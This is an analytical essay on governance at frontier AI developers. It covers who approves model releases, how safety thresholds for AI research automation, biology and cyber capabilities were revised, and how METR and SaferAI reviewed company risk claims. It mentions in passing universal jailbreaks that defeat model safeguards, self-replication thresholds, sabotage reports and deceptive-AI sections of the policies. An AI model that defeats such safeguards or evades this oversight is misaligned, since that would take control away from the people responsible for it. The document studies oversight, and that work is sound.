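OpenAI separates advice from decisions more clearly. Under its Preparedness Framework, testers put their results into a Capabilities Report, and a Safeguards Report describes the protections and the risk that remains. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company, reviews both. It judges whether the model has reached a threshold and can recommend releasing the model, testing it further or strengthening the safeguards. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and accepts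 any remaining risk.

The group has little independence. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, may reappoint them, and chooses the chair. The leadership can also decide without the group, which has no ability to "filibuster". This makes the leadership's responsibility very clear on paper, because a chief executive who overrides the group or doesn't wait for it has plainly made a personal choice.

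Outsiders can't see whether that has happened. When OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) said that an internal Safeguards Report had informed the group's recommendation and the leadership's determination that the safeguards were sufficient. The public version is a summary and doesn't disclose who made the determination or whether any member of the group objected. Sam Altman may have made it himself or designated someone else to do so.

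There are good reasons to keep some advice private. Details of the safeguards could help attackers, and advisers may speak more freely in private. But secrecy also protects everyone involved from blame if the release goes badly, because the leadership can say it listened to its experts and the experts can say they only gave advice. OpenAI could publish who made the decision and whether it followed the group's recommendation without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

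The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. In an update for the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) said the committee also had "the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved". The framework that OpenAI published two months later mentions only the board's power to reverse a decision. In October 2025, an agreement with California's attorney general, part of OpenAI's restructuring, gave the committee the power to require further safeguards or halt a release even when the applicable risk thresholds would permit it.

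This provision is unusually helpful for accountability. A committee that can halt a release even when the model is below the threshold has to explain why it let the release proceed, and can't just cite the threshold. The restructuring agreements also oblige the new corporation's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when they make safety and security decisions, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). A director therefore shouldn't be able to defend a risky release by citing the company's revenue.

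OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework assigns responsibility for compliance to companies. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's law and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the EU's code of practice, and the Irish company's directors oversee the risk for EU purposes. This is useful because regulators need a legal entity to deal with. But it doesn't answer Thompson's objection to blaming only the organisation, because these assignments don't specify any individual's duties.

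Officials also leave their roles. *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, the former head of preparedness who had been closely involved in preparing the second version of the framework, became an intern on a healthcare team at the company. A spokesperson said that Sandhini Agarwal was then the advisory group's chair. In August 2026 OpenAI dissolved the Preparedness team and gave its duties to other groups, according to the AI-generated summary in OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026).

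That same month, the company first concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says "we" reached that conclusion the previous night. The new groups may do the work just as well. But if someone asks in 2027 how OpenAI chose its tests for Astra, the people who can answer may be spread across the company or have left it.

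### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind (2025) promises "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" in its risk assessments, and version 3.1 of its framework has applied since April 2026. An explicit determination is better than treating a test result as the decision, but somebody has to make it. The February 2025 version of the framework left the approval of response plans to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" and gave three internal councils as examples, joined by "and/or". A critic can't tell from that wording which council approved a plan or who sat on it. Anyone assessing the company should ask which body approved a given release and who chaired it.

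The table compares the three companies' published procedures. For Google DeepMind it uses the 2025 wording, which may have changed.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | Specialists draft the report, and staff comment | The Safety Advisory Group | Not specified |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, plus the board and the Trust if marginal risk plays a major role | The chief executive or a designated person | One or more internal councils |
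| Who can overrule | Nobody under the policy, though the board has its general powers over executives | The board, and its safety committee under the California agreement | Not specified |
| Who is only informed | The board and the Trust in ordinary cases, and at least 200 employees | Employees who ask for a summary | Government authorities, in some serious cases |

### How employees can object

An employee may know about a flaw in an estimate long before any director does. Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of the policy, anonymously or by name, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who doesn't report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, staff must be able to take it to a board member. The company promises to investigate, to protect the person from retaliation, and to notify the board promptly if it confirms a breach that poses a material safety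 risk. It also won't use non-disparagement agreements to stop people raising safety concerns publicly. In March 2026 Anthropic published an expanded reporting policy that also lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation.

These channels work best when someone has broken a rule. An employee who thinks an analyst counted too few potential attackers probably hasn't found a breach, because the policy doesn't prescribe how to count them. At Anthropic, that employee would do better to comment on the draft Risk Report, since the comments go to the board and the Trust. An employee who learns of the problem after the comments close, or who works on a release between reports, has no equivalent route.

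OpenAI employees can raise concerns about violations of the framework and about how it is implemented. They can also request a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. This right is useful because an employee who sees that the company released a model against the group's advice could tell the board, but it depends on the employee knowing to ask.

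### What "below the threshold" looks like to an approver

A director who hears that a model is below a threshold usually can't check this and may not know how much judgment went into it. For example, OpenAI classified Astra as below its Critical level for biology, which covers help with novel biological threats. The tests measure skills related to that ability, such as predicting how changes to a protein affect its function, rather than the ability itself. OpenAI sets the score on each test that would suggest the model had reached the Critical level.

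| Test of Astra | Best reported score | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting whether variants of a virus shell will package properly | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| Predicting the function of protein variants | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Predicting which coronaviruses enter which animals' cells | 0.45 | 0.75 |

Astra was below the threshold on all three, and on a fourth test of viral evolution. However, OpenAI calls the thresholds preliminary, expects to change them, and says most were difficult to set. They are based on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. The classification may still be right, but a director who approved the release because Astra was "below Critical" was relying on several people's provisional judgment about what score would be worrying.

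Anyone who saw Astra's result on an older test, which OpenAI has since retired, should also have questioned it. The model had to find the one protein in a group of five that would bind to a target. Astra scored 0.0%, while its less capable predecessor scored 7.6%. Guessing at random would be right 20% of the time. Unless OpenAI adjusted the score for guessing, a zero suggests a problem with the test or the scoring, but in a summary it would appear only as another result below the threshold.

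Small tests can also make a finding look firmer than it is. In a test of AI research ability, Astra solved 32 of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's experiments, or 78.05%, which the company described as below its threshold for High capability. Each bug is worth about 2.4 percentage points, so approvers should ask how many more the model would have had to solve to reach the threshold.

Under OpenAI's framework, the advisory group may recommend no further action when scores stay below the indicative thresholds. A testing mistake can therefore pass through every later approval even if nobody makes another mistake. Directors don't have the time or the skills to repeat the tests, but they can ask who set the threshold, when, and what result would have changed the recommendation. Adding more approvers doesn't add scrutiny unless they ask these questions.

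### The Senior Managers Regime in British banking

After the financial crisis and a scandal over rigged interest rates, a British parliamentary commission examined why so few senior bankers had faced consequences. It concluded in 2013 that they had dodged accountability by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making". Parliament responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which took effect for banks in March 2016.

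A bank needs a regulator's approval before it appoints someone to a senior management role. It must give the regulator a written statement of that person's responsibilities and keep a map of how responsibilities are divided among its managers. Regulators also specify certain responsibilities that every bank must assign to a named individual. When a manager leaves, the bank must take reasonable steps to give the successor the information needed to do the job. A similar requirement would have been useful when OpenAI split up its Preparedness team.

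If the bank breaks a rule, regulators can look up who was responsible for that part of the business. They can penalise that manager for failing to take steps that someone in that position could reasonably have taken. Parliament intended to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but it dropped this requirement before it took effect. Regulators therefore have to prove that the manager did not act reasonably, whereas under ALARP the burden of proof is on the defendant.

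The evidence on how well the regime works is limited. About 95% of firms surveyed for a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the regime's two regulators, said it was having a positive effect on individuals' behaviour. The firms were answering their own regulator, so this is only mildly encouraging. The evaluation also had no comparison group, whereas the study of English hospitals could use Scotland to see what happened without the policy.

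By the end of April 2023, more than seven years after the regime began, the regulators had fined only two senior bankers under it. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. That case was about his own conduct, so the regulators did not need a statement of responsibilities to establish who was responsible.

The second case is much closer to a decision about an AI model. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many customers had serious trouble using their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In April 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority also fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not doing enough to make sure that the bank's main IT supplier was ready for the move. An executive who accepts that a model is "below the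 threshold" without asking how the testers know could make the same mistake.

Two fines in seven years could mean either that managers became more careful or that regulators found their failures too hard to prove. The regime also gives managers a reason to collect paperwork showing that they took reasonable steps, which is the protective behaviour Hood describes. Even so, the reasonable-steps standard suits decisions about rare catastrophes, because it depends on how carefully the manager decided rather than how things turned out.

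AI companies could adopt the written statements without waiting for a law. Anthropic's statement could name the Responsible Scaling Officer and make that person responsible for deciding when marginal risk plays a major role. OpenAI's statement could name whoever accepted the remaining risk for each major release. These voluntary statements would not carry the threat of a regulator's fines, but directors, courts and journalists would know whom to question.

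Suppose the company in the toxin case had set a limit of a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fatal attack and estimated the chance at 0.8 in 10,000. If its record contained only these figures and the word "approved", an investigator could see that the estimate was below the limit, but not who made the decision or why. A better record would name the executive who approved the release and note that the estimate assumed 50 attempts a year, that 63 would have put it over the limit, and that a colleague had argued for 70. The investigator could then ask the executive why she preferred 50.

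## Changing the threshold: what the published revisions show

Naming the person who approves a release helps less if the company can change the limit first. To judge a revision, a reader needs to know what changed, whether a model was close to the old limit, who approved the change, what reason the company published, and whether the old text is still available.

Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy, from September 2023 to July 2026. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The same two executives approve the Risk Reports, so the people who apply a threshold can also propose moving it. The Trust cannot veto a change, though it elects most of the board. Anthropic can publish a new version on the day it takes effect,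 which gives outsiders no chance to object beforehand.

In July 2026, Anthropic's policy page still linked to every earlier version of the policy. It had marked-up comparisons for most of the small revisions but none for the two big rewrites, versions 2.0 and 3.0. The change log explains most changes but doesn't record who asked for them or whether any director disagreed.

### 2024: three days late

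Anthropic's first policy required it to test its models at least every three months. In an October 2024 review of the policy's first year, the company disclosed that it had finished its latest tests three days late. Version 2.0, published at the same time, extended the interval to six months. Anthropic said that the extra days had produced better tests and that the short interval had pushed teams to favor frequency over quality.

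Anyone could see that Anthropic had missed the deadline by three days, and it responded by doubling the interval to six months. The delay was trivial, and the longer interval may well be better.

Anthropic had also promised that its tests would give warning early enough that a model could grow sixfold in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) and still be short of the dangerous level. In one domain, it had not designed its tests to establish this margin. It concluded that the science was too immature to predict it with confidence, so version 2.0 required only informal estimates of how further scaling would affect the results.

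A sixfold buffer gives about ten months of warning at the ninefold yearly growth that Anthropic later used as its example of a normal pace, and about five months at the doubled pace. Readers can't calculate a warning time from an informal estimate. But the buffer had never guaranteed those ten months, because nobody knew how to measure it.

The most worrying shortfall, which did not involve a number, was that some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Omitting them makes a model look weaker than it is. Anthropic judged that this and the other shortfalls posed minimal risk, and concluded that its policy needed more flexibility and that it needed to track its own compliance better.

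Version 2.0 also downgraded the threshold for self-replication. A model that reached it would now prompt further tests and faster preparation instead of automatically triggering stricter safeguards. Anthropic said it had adopted the threshold while still working out the threats, and no longer thought self-replication abilities required ASL-3 safeguards. It did not mention any model that had come close to the threshold.

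Anthropic also stopped specifying the tests in its policy and decided against having the board approve them in advance, because the most accurate tests changed too often. Staff instead had to make a case that each model was far enough from the thresholds. This probably led to better tests, but the directors no longer shared responsibility for choosing them.

### 2025: changes just before ASL-3

On 31 March 2025, version 2.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time the company developed models at the current one. Anthropic explained that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat groups, and promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It activated ASL-3 less than two months later.

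Version 2.2 followed on 14 May. The ASL-3 security standard was meant to protect models from theft. The earlier text had excluded from its scope only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees under a foreign state's control. The new text excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 on 22 May.

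Anthropic called this revision minor, and it amended only a footnote. The company argued that the biological and chemical danger came from large numbers of people using a model without working safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak, which defeats a model's safeguards for almost any request, was more likely to cause this than theft, and that few employees could steal a model anyway.

This is a reasonable argument about which route is more likely, but a single thief could publish the stolen model and give large numbers of people an unguarded copy. The timing also makes the argument harder to trust. Readers would need to know whether Anthropic's security already met the old wording to judge whether the change was made to correct the standard or to let the launch go ahead.

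### February 2026: the end of the pause commitment

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public promise not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe without measures to keep the risks acceptable. This implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not put those measures in place. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), effective from 24 February, removed that language.

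The new version also separated what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the industry. Protection against theft by state-backed attackers, which the old policy had required at higher capability levels, became a recommendation. Anthropic promised to maintain its existing safeguards, including ASL-3, whatever its competitors did.

The removal of AI R&D-4, the threshold for automating entry-level research, came closest to helping a particular model. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had admitted that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed this threshold. Crossing it would have obliged the company to make an affirmative case that it had dealt with the risks of misalignment. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who analysed the new version for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, note that Anthropic no longer promises such a case, though its Risk Reports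 may include some of the same analysis. Anthropic had already volunteered to write sabotage reports for its most capable models, so the change probably affected its obligations more than what it published.

Williams and Freund also found that the new version of the policy no longer included radiological and nuclear risks, as well as cyber operations, which Anthropic had previously been assessing. The new version did not explain why. They suggest that Anthropic may have come to think these risks unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

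Anthropic explained the larger changes at length, mainly citing a collective action problem. It argued that the overall risk depends on every leading developer, so if a careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

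Anthropic also gave reasons specific to the policy: ambiguous test results made it hard to persuade others that the risk was high, American politics had turned against regulation, and some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. On the last point, it cited a report by the think tank RAND, which found that the highest level of security for models was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

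Anthropic says it could have solved the problem by setting easy requirements for the later safety levels, which it had not yet defined, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Such a change would have been much worse for accountability, because the pause commitment would have remained on paper and few outsiders would have noticed that it no longer required much.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

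Karnofsky expected the change to upset people. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he argued that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But he conceded that people could easily have thought the company was binding itself.

According to GovAI, the 2023 policy originally allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to prevent it. In 2024 the company broadened this exception in a footnote, which allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic promised that it would then invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

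Some people complained that Anthropic had made the pause commitment look more binding than it was. Others argued that the commitment had been stronger than Anthropic's defenders later suggested. Williams and Freund agree that many people took the commitment to be binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

Their first reaction was "rather negative", mainly because they thought Anthropic would now be more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible signal of danger that might have moved governments to act, whereas a report that admits high risk but defends the release would not have the same effect.

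They became more positive after comparing the alternatives. If Anthropic had kept the commitment, it could have paused and fallen behind, or used the footnote and had an incentive to argue that each release added little risk, even when that wasn't true. They concluded that dropping the commitment openly was better than either, especially because the company had added Risk Reports and a public Roadmap of safety goals. They still worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding anything in return.

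It is better for a company to admit that it won't keep a commitment than to pretend it will. But Williams and Freund say they were less concerned partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. Their doubt is a reason to expect little change in the company's behaviour, but it is a poor defence of the original promise.

People may also have relied on the pause commitment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that many of the company's recruits joined because of its reputation for some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was. If the pause commitment persuaded some of them, they chose their jobs based on a promise with an escape clause in a footnote.

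Anthropic's rules let the board change the policy, so the company did not break them. However, critics can reasonably object that it left the commitment by rewriting the policy and so avoided the escape clause's requirements. To use the clause, Anthropic would have had to show that a particular competitor was passing a threshold without equivalent protection, and then press the government for regulation.

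Williams and Freund also think Anthropic could have replaced the pause with firmer promises. It could have committed to a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or required the board to approve any release above a certain level of capability. These promises would not have depended on what competitors did, and would have been far less burdensome than a pause.

### Rewording the threshold for automated research

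Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July, and some of the changes strengthened it. Version 3.2, in April 2026, let the Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. But the company also kept rewording its threshold for automated AI research as its models approached it.

Version 3.0 set that threshold at compressing two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one year. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the growth of AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers. On 2 April, version 3.1 specified the growth of AI capabilities. Anthropic wrote on its policy page that the edit did not significantly change the substance, but its change log described some of the changes to the threshold as substantive.

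The choice mattered that same month, when Anthropic argued that a productivity gain of about four times did not amount to a doubling of progress. A gain of that size would have easily crossed a threshold defined in terms of productivity. The original wording fits Anthropic's reading better, so this was probably an honest clarification. Still, it shows that when a model is close to a threshold, a clarification can determine whether the model crosses it.

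The baseline changed too. In version 3.4, it is progress without significant help from AI, including the fastest extended pace Anthropic has seen, rather than progress in 2018–2024. Suppose effective scale normally grew ninefold a year but 12-fold in the fastest period. Doubled progress would then mean 144-fold growth in a year instead of 81-fold.

In version 3.4, Anthropic also decided that AI would not cross the threshold by doubling progress if it only offset a slowdown. For example, AI progress might have slowed to half its usual pace because good ideas had become harder to find, but help from AI kept it at the usual pace. Progress would then be twice as fast as it would have been without that help, but Anthropic's reason for not counting this was that the trend might continue instead of accelerating. This makes sense if the purpose is to detect runaway improvement. But half of the company's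 progress would already depend on AI, which is a reason for concern about oversight even at a steady pace.

This version took effect on 8 July 2026, a week before the August Risk Report's assessment date for Anthropic's models. In that report, the company put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold. When an estimate is this close to the threshold, a small change in the definition can change whether the models count as having crossed it.

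Anthropic's Risk Report includes a section on its changes to the policy, including this one. It would be better still if a company that reworded a threshold when its models were near it applied both wordings to the same models and published both results, as JPMorgan should have done with its two risk models.

In May, the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons changed to cover models that could replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would otherwise need. Mowshowitz thinks this is a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that one, since a model might help an attacker in some other way.

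One revision added a numeric minimum but reduced access to Risk Reports. In version 3.0, Anthropic promised to share the unredacted reports with all staff who had regular clearance. In version 3.4, it promises to share them with at least 200 employees, because the company had grown and wanted to keep some very sensitive information to a smaller group. A reader who saw only the current version might mistake the 200-employee minimum for a new safeguard.

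### Stock-market filings and a voluntary pause

When Anthropic concluded in November 2026 that it had met the research threshold, it announced this in the documents for its share offering. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The policy stayed at version 3.4.

In its filing of 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold and deleted a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Because each filing is dated and remains public, outsiders could compare them line by line.

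Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. This was nine months after it had removed the implied commitment to pause. The pause fits the company's claim that dropping the commitment did not mean it would never slow down. Version 3.1 had also stated that Anthropic remained free to pause when the policy didn't require it.

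A company that pauses voluntarily, however, can decide both when to start and when it has done enough. If a rule requires a pause until certain safeguards are ready, outsiders can ask whether they are ready when it ends. This pause is also narrower than the old commitment, which covered training as well as general releases. In the same month, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development in general infeasible and undesirable, though he argued for slowing down.

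### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and replaced it in April 2025 with a version that included a change log. The new version added a clause about competitors and stopped tracking persuasion as a dangerous capability, leaving it to other company policies. In February 2025, OpenAI had written that its models were on the cusp of being able to help novices create known biological threats, which would have put them at its High level. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the framework, but the company's leadership makes the final decision, as it does with releases.

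Google DeepMind published its first Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and described it as exploratory. In February 2025, it added recommended security levels and a section on deceptive AI systems. It also described some safeguards as recommendations for the industry and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others did the same. A year later, Anthropic similarly distinguished its own commitments from its recommendations for the industry, and in doing so withdrew a much firmer promise than Google DeepMind had made.

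The September 2025 version added a threshold for harmful manipulation and reworded the one for cyberattacks. Previously, a model crossed the cyber threshold if it reduced the cost or resources needed for high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more. The new wording refers instead to additional expected harm at a severe scale. A few months before the change, Google DeepMind had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro triggered its early warning for the old threshold but did not reach the threshold. Expected harm is closer to what matters than an attacker's costs, but outsiders can test for a tenfold saving more easily than for an unspecified amount of harm. Google DeepMind moved to version 3.1 in April 2026.

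All three companies have made some of their safeguards depend on their competitors, but in different ways.

| Policy | How competitors affect the company's safeguards | What the company has to establish or do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | It may loosen them in an extreme emergency | A reckless developer is about to cause a catastrophe that AI could help to prevent |
| Anthropic, 2024 | It may lower them if a competitor passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent protection | Make a case for regulation to the US government |
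| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | It may not adopt some of them unless others do | No specific test |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It may adjust them if a competitor releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection | Confirm the facts, announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully raise overall risk, and stay more protective than the competitor |
| Anthropic, 2026 | It will delay its most capable models to contain the risk if it is clearly ahead, or to match competitors that all have strong safeguards | Clear evidence of its lead, or strong evidence about every relevant competitor |

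OpenAI's clause is the easiest to check because the company has to announce any use of it. The clause also limits a race to the bottom, since two companies that had it could not both use it to undercut each other. Each would have to remain more protective than the other. But OpenAI itself judges whether the overall risk has risen, and the company has a commercial interest in concluding that it has not.

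Anthropic's 2026 version reversed the effect of uncertainty about competitors. Under the 2024 clause, the company started with strong safeguards and needed a reason to lower them, so they stayed in place if it couldn't tell what a competitor was doing. Now it has to delay only if it has good evidence about its competitors. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of these situations applies. In those cases it promises to use its best judgment, and it may still choose to be cautious.

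Conversely, the 2026 policy promises that if a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to do so, though it won't necessarily delay a release. Williams and Freund think this could support a race to the top.

### What the precise wording contributed

Precise wording made these changes easy to see. If Anthropic had promised to test "regularly", nobody could have found that it was three days late. It is also easier to notice that a reference to a tenfold saving in attack costs has been removed than that the meaning of "severe" has shifted. The old sentence about not training or deploying models was just as clear, so people could see that it was gone and demand an explanation.

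Precise rules did not stop the companies from making the changes, and may even have encouraged some of them, because it is easier to show that a company has broken a precise rule. After its first year, Anthropic replaced its three-month interval with a longer one and its sixfold buffer with an informal estimate. If every disclosure of a broken rule leads to a looser one, a policy could gradually lose the numbers most useful for holding the company to account.

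Anthropic's research threshold is a clear counterexample. The company made it more detailed over time and then declared that it had been met, but by then crossing it no longer implied a pause. These few revisions can't show whether companies remove precise limits because they are precise or because they are burdensome, and some of the old limits were badly designed.

Mowshowitz takes these policies seriously but no longer literally. He expects a company to change or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat the threshold as crossed if a model is obviously dangerous in the way the rule was meant to detect. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have generally made good release decisions. If he is right, the public is relying more on the judgment of a few executives than on the written policies, which mainly provide a standard for questioning those executives.

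Anthropic already has a better rule for its Roadmap. It promises to try not to make a goal less ambitious simply because it can't achieve it. It also archives former goals in their original wording, so anyone can compare a result with the original promise. For example, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists a goal from February 2026 to find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty combined (a bug bounty pays outsiders for finding flaws). The target date was 1 January 2027, and the company reported that it had met the goal on 6 October. The policy contains no similar promise about weakening its capability thresholds.

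A company could also agree not to apply a looser threshold to any model it had already begun to test. Suppose that in the toxin case the company estimated a 2 in 10,000 chance of a fatal attack and, a month before the launch, raised its limit from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. It could then truthfully say the model was below the threshold. If the old limit still applied, the company could release the model only by overriding that limit, and a named executive would have to explain why.

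## Checking from outside: evaluators, regulators and courts

An executive who has to explain an override only to colleagues has a fairly friendly audience. Outsiders may be harder to satisfy, but they need to see the evidence, and at least one of them needs the power to act on it. Evaluators have seen some of the evidence but cannot stop a release. Regulators and courts have the power to act but have hardly used it on AI thresholds yet.

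### METR's review of the February Risk Report

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, is an unusually detailed check of one of Anthropic's risk judgments. It examined Anthropic's claim that there was a "very low" risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of the company's entry-level researchers. It treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields, so it concluded that the risk was low in those fields too.

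Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of the automated tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 40% had to choose the same answer as someone who thought it was 0.1%. If all 16 had thought it was 40%, they would all have given the lowest answer, even though a 40% chance is not very low.

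Anthropic wrote that none of the 16 participants believed the model met the threshold, but five had first given a different answer. Anthropic had contacted those five, and it reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question.

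METR also thought the survey might have led people to give low answers. The opening line said that Anthropic would use the survey to rule the next safety level in or out, and one heading referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with employees whose answers implied more risk. METR had no reason to think the company had pressed them hard, though it saw only summaries of those conversations. Employees who knew which answer Anthropic preferred might still have given it without being pressed.

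METR could make these criticisms because it saw the survey questions, an internal review of the report and some results from Anthropic's monitoring for faster progress. It also found a gap in the argument without needing private evidence. Ruling out full automation doesn't rule out the danger, because models that did all the engineering, ran all the experiments and analysed the results could speed up research enormously even if people still chose its direction.

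METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its rating. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests and months of public use had produced no sign that the model could automate a scientific field. This evidence supports the rating, but it came after the model's release, so it can't show that Anthropic had good enough grounds for the rating in February.

METR, an informed outsider, questioned Anthropic and judged its reasoning, but the judgment had only minor consequences and carried no penalty. METR sent Anthropic its objections in March and a draft in April. It expected Anthropic to correct the statement about the missing answer and to add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements, so alongside the original review it published an updated one that dropped those two objections. It also recommended a larger survey with neutral wording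 and an answer option such as "<1% chance". Anthropic had the right to veto the whole review but didn't, and it made no redactions.

### Whether a number would have been easier to test

If Anthropic had claimed a less than 1% chance of Opus 4.6 replacing an entry-level researcher within three months, anyone who saw the survey form would have noticed that an answer of "<50%" could not support the claim. When the chance is described as "very low", a reader first has to work out what the company is claiming.

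A number would have been much less useful for checking the claim against events, because three uneventful months would be only 1.65 times as likely with a 1% chance as with a 40% chance.

The threshold was numeric by the time of the August Risk Report, so the report's public and private versions can be meaningfully compared. The public version put the acceleration below a factor of two, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR would have found it much harder to show what the public wording left out if the threshold had been "dramatic acceleration".

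In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's scores on a combined set of benchmarks rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. But other assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well. METR's June measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also depended heavily on how METR chose to treat the results (METR, 2026). People should therefore question an outside evaluator's number as carefully as a company's.

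Sam McCandlish, whom Brinsa identifies as Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, responded to METR's findings on X. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and he defended the redactions while admitting that they made METR's work harder to check. This was a public explanation from the person whose job is to apply the threshold, but he could choose which questions to answer.

METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Mowshowitz wants Congress to see the full report and supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic. Unlike the Senate subcommittee that investigated JPMorgan, METR depends on what a company agrees to show it and lets it publish.

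### Scoring the published policies

Outsiders without access to a company's internal information can still examine its written promises. In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at SaferAI scored twelve companies' policies against 65 weighted criteria in December 2025. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They published a score for each company on each criterion, with quotations, reasons and suggested improvements, so a company that disagrees can see what to dispute.

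Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best competitor's practice on each criterion.

| Area | Median score | Score with every competitor's best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
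| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Companies could therefore improve their governance a lot by copying one another, but this would help less with risk analysis, which includes setting limits. Every company scored below 25% for defining its risk tolerance, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The researchers also found that most policies didn't make clear who had the final decision or a veto, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

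These scores measure how closely the policies follow SaferAI's view of good risk management, which includes numeric tolerances, so a company that had good reasons to reject such tolerances would lose marks. The researchers acknowledge that they scored whether commitments were present rather than how good they were, and that companies may not follow them. A company could raise its score by publishing a precise tolerance, even if it then ignored it.

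The Future of Life Institute's broader *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) also gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, although OpenAI led on risk assessment because it ran a wider range of tests and worked with more varied outside testers. xAI got a failing grade even though its 2025 policy had some of the most explicit pass marks in the industry, so stating a number evidently isn't enough to get a good grade.

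### Evaluators inside the companies

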